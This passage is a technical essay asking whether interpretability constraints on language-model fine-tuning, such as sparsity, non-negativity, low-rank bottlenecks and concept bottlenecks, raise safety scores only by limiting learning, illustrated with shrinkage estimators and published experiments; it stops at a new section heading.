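# Whether interpretability constraints act as hidden regularizers and mislead safety conclusions

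## Two explanations for a safety gain in a more interpretable model

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Large networks are hard to interpret, so some researchers add restrictions to training, called interpretability constraints, to make them easier to read. They force most of the network's internal numbers to zero, forbid negative ones, pass information through a narrow layer (a bottleneck), or allow further training to change the network only along directions they can name. These constraints also limit what the network can learn. Limiting what a model can fit during training is called regularization, and it is a common way to make models do better on new data. If a network trained this way is both easier to read and safer, the regularization alone may explain why it is safer.

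Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported a result of this kind in *Beyond Interpretability*. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and trained it further to label sentences as positive or negative in tone. They trained one copy with the standard procedure and another with the changes to the network constrained to be sparse (mostly zeros) and non-negative. An automatic judge then scored both copies' answers to risky prompts. The average unsafe score was 7.90 for the standard copy and 3.53 for the constrained one, compared with 4.83 for the model before this further training.

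Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the constrained copy did better, without choosing between them. Better-separated features may make a model more robust, and keeping features separate during training may act as "an effective regularizer". A developer would act differently on each. If the separation itself caused the gain, better features should bring more safety, and an auditor who reads them learns something about why the model behaves well. If the gain came from limiting learning, a lower learning rate might have worked just as well, and the auditor learns very little. An interpretability constraint is a hidden regularizer when its effect comes from limiting learning and nobody has measured or reported that.

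### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, and its activation is a single number.

A feature is a unit or direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for something in the input, such as French text or a polite refusal. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers choose the feature's label, so it needs to be checked.

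Many single neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common example, repeated by the AI developer Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons would be the obvious features if they were monosemantic, meaning each responded to one concept.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

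$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ activations, the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are feature directions, and the non-negative amounts $a_j$ are mostly zero for any one input. With more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so features overlap and one neuron takes part in many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$ from a large dictionary of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_j$, with only a few of the amounts $z_j$ above zero. The standard training objective is to minimize

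$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1.$$

The left term penalizes poor reconstruction, the right term penalizes using many directions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to reconstruct lists of 2,304 activations with 80 to 320 directions active at a time.

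Training an SAE does not alter the model it describes. The SAE becomes a constraint when someone replaces the original activations with its output or uses its directions to steer further training. A simple way to use its output is a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold while the model stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information it detects, but not that the model uses that information.

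### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

Separating features can explain a safety gain only if the ordinary model's features are tangled. Many researchers still assume they are. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), for example, describes each neuron as contributing to several features in a way that depends on context.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its founding evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now attributes the mess in Inception v1 to design faults in its later layers and to weak tools for examining them. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive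 and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. Earlier work had mostly examined what makes it fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adds the name "John" both when the text calls for the author of a Gospel and when it calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. That neuron is polysemantic if judged by its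 inputs but not if judged by its output, so a good part of the disagreement is about which of the two to count.

Other evidence points the same way, with limits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations studied in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, though the paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. In the four families of conventional design, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per word fragment but a greater number.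 Within the Gemma 3 family, that number grows roughly twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. In a press account, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of top models' workings is understood.

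A safety result can be judged without settling this question, but whoever reports it now has to measure how separated the neurons' jobs are in the unconstrained model. If each neuron already does mostly one job, a constraint has less tangling to remove, and separation is less able to explain a large gain. Readability may not require a constraint at all. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with their own unmodified neurons about as well as with trained methods.

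### Fine-tuning, LoRA and regularization

Developers train a language model on billions of word fragments, then train it again to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training after these stages, usually on a small dataset for one job. It tends to weaken the model's safety even when the data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on a Llama-2 and a Mistral model succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. The remedies it investigates can be applied without interpreting the model's features. They come from continual learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with networks that forget old skills as they learn new ones.

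*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys explanations for why fine-tuning can make models less safe. One is that a safety-trained model sits in a "safe basin" in the space of possible weights, and fine-tuning pushes the weights out of it when the best weights for the task differ from the best weights for safety. If that is right, anything that reduces how far the weights move should leave the model safer, even if it was designed for another purpose.

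Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W_0 + AB$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $A$ has eight columns and $B$ has eight rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. LoRA therefore already limits what the model can learn. Zhang and colleagues limited the constrained copy in their experiment further by setting negative values to zero before, between and after the two matrices.

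Many regularizers are not designed to make a model interpretable. Weight decay shrinks large weights, early stopping ends training before the model has memorized its examples, and a KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Engineers can adjust how strongly each one constrains the model. An interpretability constraint also has a strength, even if nobody measures it. Researchers can gauge constraint strength by how high the training loss stays, how large the weight update is, or how far the model ends up from the original.

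### How a constraint can raise a safety score

One explanation is that the more interpretable model keeps its features separate. In a network whose features overlap, some of the components used to judge a sentence's tone may also be used for refusals, so training on tone disturbs refusals. When each concept has its own direction, training can adjust one without changing the other. If this explanation is right, the safety gain should be larger when the features are more separate, and it should persist even when the constrained update is as large as the ordinary one.

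Under the limited-learning explanation, the constrained copy changes less during fine-tuning and so keeps more of its original safety. The safety gain should then depend on how far the model moves from its starting point, and any equally strong restriction should reproduce it. But when the fine-tuning data teach safety, learning less should make the model less safe. Damage also does not always grow with training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and found that safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and recovered later. A constraint that only delays training by one pass could therefore raise or lower the safety score.

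The constraint may also change the measured harm rate without changing how dangerous the model is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues put 1,840 unsafe questions to their fine-tuned models. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no tasks often answered these questions with a single letter or word. Such answers help nobody do harm, yet Llama Guard, an automatic judge, marked many of them unsafe, and it reported higher harm rates for less coherent text. If a constraint kept a model from overfitting to the one-word format, the model would keep writing proper refusals and its safety score would improve, even though neither version was dangerous. The gain would then come from both limited learning and the way harm was measured. Vishnubhotla and colleagues would also have reached different conclusions about fine-tuning with a different judge or set of questions.

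The sentiment task in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also requires a one-word answer, and their constrained copy scored 3.53 against the untouched model's 4.83. A weaker update that only preserved existing safety should score between 4.83 and 7.90. So either the constraint did more than preserve existing safety, or the form of the answers partly affected the judge's scores. They used a different judge, ShieldGemma, whose errors may not be in the same direction, and only reading the answers could show which explanation is right.

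### Three claims and what each needs

"This interpretable method makes models safer" can mean three things, and the evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the constraint improves safety. To support it, a researcher fine-tunes the same model on the same data with and without the constraint, repeats this with several random seeds, checks that the answers are coherent, and uses more than one judge. The constrained model also has to learn the task, since a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would stay as safe as it was before. This evidence is enough for a developer who only wants a safer product. The gain is real whatever the mechanism, though the mechanism may affect whether it carries over to another model or dataset.

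A stronger claim is that readability improves safety. Being readable doesn't by itself change how a network behaves, so either the property that makes it readable, such as separation, also makes it safer, or people read it and act on what they find. Testing whether separation improves safety requires a matched regularizer, meaning an ordinary one with no interpretability content, tuned to restrict learning equally strongly. It also requires measuring readability. For their language model, Zhang and colleagues report sparsity, which doesn't guarantee readability, with about 46 percent of the update's internal activations at zero after the sentiment training.

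The most specific interpretation of a safety gain is that the particular concept the researchers identified improves safety. Testing this calls for a placebo constraint, which keeps the form of the original but replaces its meaningful content with random or irrelevant content. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), shows why such a test is needed. They selected SAE features whose average activation differed between safe and unsafe responses, built a set of perpendicular directions from them, and initialized LoRA with those directions before training on safety data. On Gemma-2-2B, 96.8 percent of answers were safe, compared with 87.6 percent for plain LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters. They attribute the gain to the disentangled features. But their initialization also differs from plain LoRA's in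 its scale and in its use of perpendicular directions, and their main comparisons don't include an initialization with random perpendicular directions of the same scale.

In a separate test, they amplified the chosen features and saw up to 32 percent less toxic output. This is decent evidence that the features affect behaviour, but it leaves open whether the features' meaning caused the gain in training. Another of their results fits poorly with the readability claim. Adding a penalty that held the model's activations closer to the readable directions lowered the safe share from 96.8 to 95.2 percent. Korznikov and colleagues also found that random content can do surprisingly well. SAEs with parts frozen at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

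Suppose ordinary fine-tuning leaves 20 percent of answers unsafe and adding the interpretability constraint reduces that to 8 percent, a gain of 12 percentage points. If a matched regularizer leaves 9 percent unsafe, the constraint still improves safety, but its readability accounts for at most 1 point of the gain. If the matched regularizer and the placebo both leave 15 percent unsafe, 7 of the 12 points depend on content in the constraint that neither of them has.

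### When the regularization depends on the insight

A safety gain that comes from limiting learning is not necessarily spurious. In a hypothetical case, fine-tuning data would teach a model medical vocabulary and, by accident, a habit of flattering the user. A researcher finds the direction for flattery and blocks updates along it, and the model learns the vocabulary but not the habit. Blocking a random direction of the same size does nothing useful. The whole gain comes from limiting learning, but it also depends entirely on knowing what to limit. In causal terms, the limit is a mediator, a step between the insight and the result, so the insight and the limit are not competing explanations.

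The rival to the interpretability explanation is therefore that a constraint with no content, or with the wrong content, would have improved safety just as much. This is a narrower claim than "it was regularization". In real cases, any constraint will often produce part of the gain, while the rest requires a constraint with the right content.

Even when a constraint beats its placebo, the gain may not come from interpretability, because a constraint can contain useful information from other sources. SafeLoRA, a method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its base model, which lacks safety training. When a fine-tuning update strays too far from that difference, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. This constraint targets safety without requiring anyone to identify features. To attribute a safety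 gain to interpreting features, a researcher therefore has to compare against a constraint like SafeLoRA as well as a random one.

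## How sparsity, non-negativity and bottlenecks act as regularization

A model trained on a limited set of examples learns both a real pattern and quirks of those particular examples. A constraint that rules out some settings of the model makes it learn less of both. The model improves if learning fewer quirks helps more than losing some of the pattern hurts, and this can happen whether or not anyone can interpret the constrained model. For simple statistical models, an exact formula gives the size of the improvement, so we can calculate how much of a gain depends on knowing the right features.

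### Shrinking everything equally

Suppose there are $n$ true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ and one noisy measurement of each,

$$y_i = \mu_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i,$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In fine-tuning, $y_i$ could stand for the change to the model along direction $i$ that best fits the training data, and $\mu_i$ for the change that would be best with unlimited data. The task is to turn the measurements into estimates $\hat\mu_i$ with a small expected squared error, $\mathbb{E}\sum_i(\hat\mu_i-\mu_i)^2$. Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, reviews the main results for this model.

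Suppose we measure 100 values with noise of variance 1, where five of the true values are 4 and the other 95 are zero. Without a constraint, we use the raw measurements as our estimates, and each has an expected squared error of 1, for a total of 100.

The crudest constraint multiplies every measurement by the same factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expected error is then

$$n\sigma^2\gamma^2 + (1-\gamma)^2 S, \qquad S = \sum_i \mu_i^2.$$

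The left term is the noise that still gets through, and the right term is the signal lost to shrinking. Here $S = 5 \times 16 = 80$. The best factor is $S/(n\sigma^2+S)$, about 0.44, and it gives an error of

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 S}{n\sigma^2+S} = \frac{100\times 80}{180} \approx 44.4.$$

The method removes more than half of the error, even though it treats all 100 values alike. Weight decay works the same way in this model. Adding a penalty $c\sum_i\hat\mu_i^2$ to the squared misfit gives $\hat\mu_i = y_i/(1+c)$.

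Not knowing $S$ in advance matters little, because the James–Stein estimator computes its shrinkage factor from the measurements. Its error in this example is at most 46.0, by a bound that Johnstone gives.

Uniform shrinkage also works equally well in any basis, meaning any set of perpendicular axes for the 100 values. Rotating the axes changes the individual $\mu_i$ but not $S$, so the error stays the same. A network's neurons form one basis, and a set of perpendicular feature directions can form another. A regularizer that shrinks everything equally gives the same gain in both, so the gain is not evidence for or against either basis.

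### Sparsity

A sparsity constraint sets most numbers to exactly zero. The L1 penalty, which appeared in the SAE objective, does this by adding the absolute size of each number to the loss. For a single measured number $u$, the penalized estimate is the value $v$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-u)^2 + \lambda|v|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For positive $v$ the slope of this expression is $v-u+\lambda$, which is zero at $v=u-\lambda$. That solution is positive only if $u$ is larger than $\lambda$. Negative numbers behave as a mirror image, and for any $u$ between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ the minimum lies at zero. The result is soft thresholding:

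$$v = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\max(|u|-\lambda,\,0).$$

With $\lambda=3$, a measured 2 becomes 0 and a measured 4 becomes 1. Large values survive, but they lose 3.

Penalizing the count of non-zero numbers avoids that loss. Each non-zero $v$ adds $\lambda$ to the penalty whatever its size, so keeping $u$ is better than setting it to zero when $u^2/2$ exceeds $\lambda$. The resulting rule, called hard thresholding, leaves $u$ unchanged when $|u|$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and sets it to zero when $|u|$ is below. Top-k selection has no penalty weight and keeps the $k$ largest numbers.

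*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proves that three standard SAE activation functions are exact solutions of penalized problems like the one above, with the added requirement that no number be negative. A shifted ReLU, which subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero, corresponds to the L1 penalty. JumpReLU corresponds to a penalty on the number of nonzero entries, and TopK to a cap on that number. A TopK SAE therefore regularizes its code even though its training loss contains no sparsity penalty.

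The L1 penalty has a second interpretation, which bears on claims that sparse models are robust. The Lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Let $\mathbf{y}$ now be a list of $n$ targets, let $\mathbf{X}$ be a table whose column $\mathbf{X}_j$ holds the values of feature $j$ on the $n$ examples, and let $\beta_j$ be that feature's coefficient. Suppose each column may be wrong by some disturbance $\boldsymbol\delta_j$ of length at most $c_j$, and that the fit has to be good in the worst case. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that

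$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol\delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\Big\|\mathbf{y}-\sum_j\beta_j(\mathbf{X}_j+\boldsymbol\delta_j)\Big\|_2 = \|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|.$$

The disturbances change the residual (the part of $\mathbf{y}$ that the fit leaves unexplained) by $\sum_j\beta_j\boldsymbol\delta_j$, whose length is at most $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$, so the worst case can't exceed the right-hand side. The two are equal when every $\boldsymbol\delta_j$ has its maximum length and lies along the residual, with its sign chosen so that all the changes add up. With equal $c_j$, the extra term is the Lasso penalty. The formula uses the length of the residual where the usual Lasso uses its square, but *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook that restates the result, treats the two as essentially equivalent, with only the penalty weight changing.

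So sparse linear regression is robust to small errors in its inputs, and the proof doesn't require the features to be meaningful. The L1 penalty corresponds to a separate limit on the disturbance to each feature. A single limit on the total size of the disturbances instead produces an L2 penalty on the length of $\boldsymbol\beta$, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) derives the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, from disturbances of both kinds. These results don't cover wrong labels or adversarial prompts, and for a deep network they are at best an analogy.

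In the same paper, Xu and colleagues prove that a method that favours sparse solutions can't be stable, where stability means that changing one training example changes the solution only slightly. If two features are nearly identical, a small change in the data can switch the Lasso from one to the other. An explanation based on the chosen feature will then change, even though the predictions may hardly change.

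### What the right basis is worth

Hard thresholding does much better than uniform shrinkage in the 100-value example, provided the axes are right. It sets every measurement between $-3$ and 3 to zero and keeps the rest. Few of the 95 coordinates that contain only noise go beyond the threshold, and together they contribute an error of 2.8. The five real values contribute 15.7, mostly because noise pushes a 4 below the threshold about 16 percent of the time, adding 16 to the error each time. The total error is 18.5.

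Rotating the axes can spread the same total signal evenly over all 100 coordinates. Each true value is then $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, and $S$ is still 80. The same threshold now has an expected error of 89.6, which is still below 100 but worse than the 80 from setting every estimate to zero. In this basis, the threshold gets its small gain by discarding nearly everything, including the signal.

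In a basis where the signal is sparse, the threshold reduces the error by 81.5. Uniform shrinkage achieves 55.6 of that, about two thirds, with no information about which directions matter. The remaining 25.9 requires that basis. Someone who also knew which five coordinates carried the signal could keep only those, for an error of 5.

A placebo gives a very different split. Comparing the threshold in the sparse basis with the same threshold in the evenly spread one suggests that 71.1 of the 81.5 depends on the basis. But the placebo is a poor baseline, because a threshold of 3 suits only the sparse basis. The features can be credited only with their advantage over the best alternative that lacks them, which here is uniform shrinkage. An experimenter who ran only the placebo would credit the features with nearly three times too much.

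The measured benefit of the features also depends on how the comparison regularizer is matched to the threshold. The threshold is a strong constraint by training error, since its estimates leave a squared misfit of 97 to the measurements, while the best uniform shrinkage leaves 56. Shrinking harder, until the misfit is also 97, raises the error on the true values from 44.4 to about 50 and the apparent benefit of the features from 26 to 32. It is safer to report both comparisons, one with the regularizer tuned to the same training error and one with it tuned for the best result.

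Real SAEs depend on the arrangement of the data in a similar way. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE's encoder as a linear map followed by a step that, for ReLU and TopK, moves the result to the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, that set contains every vector with no negative entries. TopK also limits each vector to at most $k$ non-zero entries. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK SAEs need concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. In tests ranging from artificial data to real model activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke these conditions. The way an SAE enforces sparsity therefore includes an assumption about how concepts are arranged, and this assumption can differ between two equally sparse SAEs.

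### Non-negativity

How much a non-negativity constraint limits learning depends on the features. If each feature appears twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed, the constraint doesn't limit a regression at all, because any regression can then be written with non-negative coefficients.

In the 100-value example, a non-negativity constraint replaces each negative measurement with zero. This halves the error from the 95 noise coordinates to 47.5 and barely changes the five real values, which contribute an error of 5. The total is 52.5, a little worse than uniform shrinkage. But if the five true values were $-4$, the constraint would set them to zero and the total error would be 127.5, worse than with no constraint.

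Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, worked out when the constraint is a strong regularizer. They scale every column of $\mathbf{X}$ so that $\|\mathbf{X}_j\|_2^2=n$, and define

$$\tau_0^2 = \min_{\mathbf{w}} \tfrac{1}{n}\|\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ ranges over all lists of non-negative weights that sum to 1. It follows directly that for any non-negative coefficients

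$$\tfrac{1}{n}\|\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \tau_0^2\Big(\sum_j\beta_j\Big)^2.$$

If $\tau_0$ is well above zero, large coefficients always produce large predictions, since no negative coefficient can cancel them. Large predictions fit noise badly, so the coefficients stay small. Slawski and Hein show that fitting pure noise under the constraint amounts to fitting it with slightly altered features plus a penalty proportional to $(\sum_j\beta_j)^2$, the square of the L1 penalty, even though the original objective has no explicit penalty. They call such a set of features self-regularizing.

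With 100 features, $\tau_0^2$ is 0.505 if the cosine of the angle between every pair of columns is 0.5, and 0.01 if all the columns are perpendicular. Slawski and Hein show that in the perpendicular case the constraint no longer prevents overfitting. It only clips the negative half of the noise, as in the 100-value example. Non-negativity therefore regularizes most when features overlap and point broadly the same way, and much less when they are cleanly separate. Researchers who adopt the constraint usually want separate features, so it may regularize most in the models where it has done least to separate them.

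In finance, a non-negativity constraint can help even when it is wrong. Suppose an investor chooses portfolio weights $w_i$, summing to 1, to minimize the variance $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{C}\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{C}$ is a covariance matrix estimated from past returns. A negative weight is a short sale, a bet against a stock. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain why forbidding short sales can reduce risk even when the portfolio with the lowest true variance contains them.

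At the constrained solution there is a number $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for each stock, which measures how hard the constraint is holding its weight up. It is zero for every stock the investor actually holds. The solution satisfies $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{w}-\boldsymbol\lambda=\kappa\mathbf{1}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Now change the covariance matrix to

$$\tilde C_{ij} = C_{ij}-\lambda_i-\lambda_j.$$

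Because the weights sum to 1 and $\lambda_i w_i=0$ for every stock, $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{C}\mathbf{w}-\boldsymbol\lambda=\kappa\mathbf{1}$, which is the condition for the lowest-variance portfolio under $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}$ with short sales allowed. Forbidding short sales thus gives the same portfolio as allowing them and lowering some covariances. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later restated this proposition in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, while correcting the proof of another.

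For example, suppose two stocks have estimated variances of 1 and 4 and an estimated covariance of 1.5. The unconstrained solution puts 125 percent of the money in the safer stock and $-25$ percent in the riskier one. Forbidding short sales puts all the money in the safer stock, which is what the unconstrained solution would do if the covariance were 1.0 and the larger variance were 3. Stocks that receive negative weights tend to have high estimated covariances, and the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high by chance, so lowering them usually moves them toward their true values.

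Suppose the true covariance is 1.1 and the estimate is 1.5. The best portfolio then has a short position of about 4 percent, so the non-negativity constraint is wrong. It still lowers the true variance from 1.125, for the unconstrained portfolio computed from the estimate, to 1. If the estimate had been correct, the constraint would have raised the variance from 0.875 to 1. A gain from non-negativity is therefore weak evidence that the quantities really are non-negative.

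Concepts in language models may well take negative values as well as positive ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts have two opposite directions, such as male and female, and that an SAE without negative values has to split each concept into two features or lose one direction. Their alternative keeps the feature values with the largest absolute size, whether positive or negative. In tests on four language models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and they judged its features more interpretable.

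### Bottlenecks

A rank-$r$ LoRA update to a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters, compared with $dk$ for the full matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 update has 0.8 percent as many parameters as the full matrix. The update has slightly fewer degrees of freedom, $r(d+k-r)$, because it is the product of two thin matrices and different pairs can have the same product.

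The restriction is more specific than the count suggests. In the LoRA update $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}$, the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ takes 16 weighted sums of the layer's input, and $\mathbf{A}$ turns these into a change along 16 directions of its output. The update can't respond to the other 4,080 dimensions of the input. But training determines the 16 directions, so the bottleneck limits how many input directions the update can respond to, not which ones.

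*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on Llama-2-7B, now an old model, by fine-tuning it on programming instructions and testing it on short programming problems. After four passes through the training data, the model solved 36 percent of the problems at rank 16, 42 percent at rank 64 and 50 percent at rank 256, which equals the best result of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning damaged the model's general abilities more, with an average score of 0.414 on three tests of language understanding and reasoning, against 0.509 at rank 64. Rank can therefore be used to adjust the strength of the constraint, at least on code.

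A low-rank update is probably more than a weaker version of an ordinary one. At rank 256, LoRA learned as much about programming as full fine-tuning and forgot less, though on mathematics it forgot nearly as much. The two methods also leave weight matrices with very different structures, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA prevents forgetting better than ordinary regularizers do. They compared it with two settings of weight decay and two of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With either regularizer, the model learned and forgot roughly as much as it did with full fine-tuning, so these settings hardly restricted it. Neither regularizer was matched to LoRA, and the comparison can't show how a stronger setting would have done.

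Nominal rank can also be a poor measure of how strong the constraint is. *Stable rank* measures how many directions an update uses substantially. It is the sum of the update's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, where each singular value is the update's strength along a separate direction. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* attributes LoRA's success to updates that keep a low stable rank even when the nominal rank is high. Generalization worsened once the stable rank passed a threshold that varied with the task and the model. Two runs at rank 64 may therefore restrict learning by different amounts, so an experimenter needs to measure the update itself.

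A concept bottleneck restricts the information available for the final prediction. The model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the label from those alone. With $m$ yes/no concepts, the final stage can receive at most $2^m$ different inputs, so ten concepts allow at most 1,024. Two photographs with the same ten concept predictions must get the same label, even if they differ in other ways.

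The bottleneck discards any information the concepts don't capture. This includes accidents of the training set, such as a forest background that happened to appear behind one species, and useful details that nobody put on the list. Discarding the accidents makes overfitting harder. But ten arbitrary yes/no questions would also limit the final stage to 1,024 possible inputs, so the concepts' names matter only if these ten questions keep useful information and drop misleading information better than other questions would.

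Many concept bottlenecks don't restrict information this much. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training requires each component of the middle layer to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. For example, the difference between a probability of 0.91 and 0.93 for "has a hooked beak" could encode something about the background. In the worst case, a single component could encode the whole input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the final label than the true concept does. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in a published design whose final stage takes continuous concept scores as input.

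One remedy for a leaky bottleneck is to round every concept to yes or no. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls each component towards a fixed value, $3$ if its concept is yes and $-3$ if it is no, which leaves little room for other information. A leaky bottleneck may regularize very little, so we can't tell how much a model's learning is restricted just from knowing that its middle layer has named concepts.

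### Signs of regularization and their limits

Regularization usually has recognizable effects. The constrained model is less accurate on its training data than an unconstrained one. Its advantage on new data grows with the noise and shrinks as the dataset grows, because averaging $m$ independent measurements divides the variance of the noise by $m$. On clean data it has little or no advantage, and a constraint that is too strong hurts performance.

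The 100-value example illustrates all these points. The table gives its expected error at four noise levels, with the threshold always set at three standard deviations of the noise.

| Noise variance | No constraint | Best uniform shrinkage | Threshold in the right basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 66.7 | 86.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 44.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 19.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Measuring every value four times and averaging would reduce the noise variance from 1 to 0.25. The gain from uniform shrinkage would fall from 55.6 to 6.0, and the gain from the threshold from 81.5 to 23.1. Both gains vanish as the noise goes to zero, and both methods fit the measurements less closely than an unconstrained fit does. A researcher who found all these signs of regularization in a constrained model could not tell from them which of the two methods was at work. Knowing the right features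 helps here by removing noise, so it produces the same signs as a method without that knowledge. At the highest noise level, the method without that knowledge performs better.

Percentages look more promising, but only when all the error comes from noise. In that case, as the noise variance falls from 4 to 0.01, the share of the error that uniform shrinkage removes drops from 83 to 1 percent, while the share that the threshold removes rises from 78 to 92 percent. If every entry in the table also had a fixed error of 20, for example from an unreliable judge, the threshold would remove only about 4 percent of the error at the lowest noise level.

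A constraint may still act as a regularizer even if it doesn't lower training accuracy and its benefit doesn't shrink with more data. A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit them all perfectly in many ways, and a constraint may determine which of these solutions it reaches. In a safety experiment, the unwanted part of the data may also be a consistent set of harmful examples rather than random noise. More data of that kind would not average the harm away, so the benefit of limiting learning could stay the same or grow.

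The two methods in the table respond differently to a change of basis. At a noise variance of 1, randomly rotating the axes raises the threshold's error from 18.5 to about 83 but leaves the error of uniform shrinkage at 44.4.

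## A case in full: monosemantic features, noise and fine-tuning

The paper by Zhang and colleagues, posted in October 2024 and revised in 2025, is still the fullest argument that monosemantic features make models more robust. Most of its evidence comes from image classifiers, where the researchers could add a known amount of noise and compare accuracy on training images with accuracy on new ones. The safety result for Llama-2 is a small part of the paper. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a direct reply, so the argument depends on the paper's own experiments and appendices.

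### Making image features non-negative

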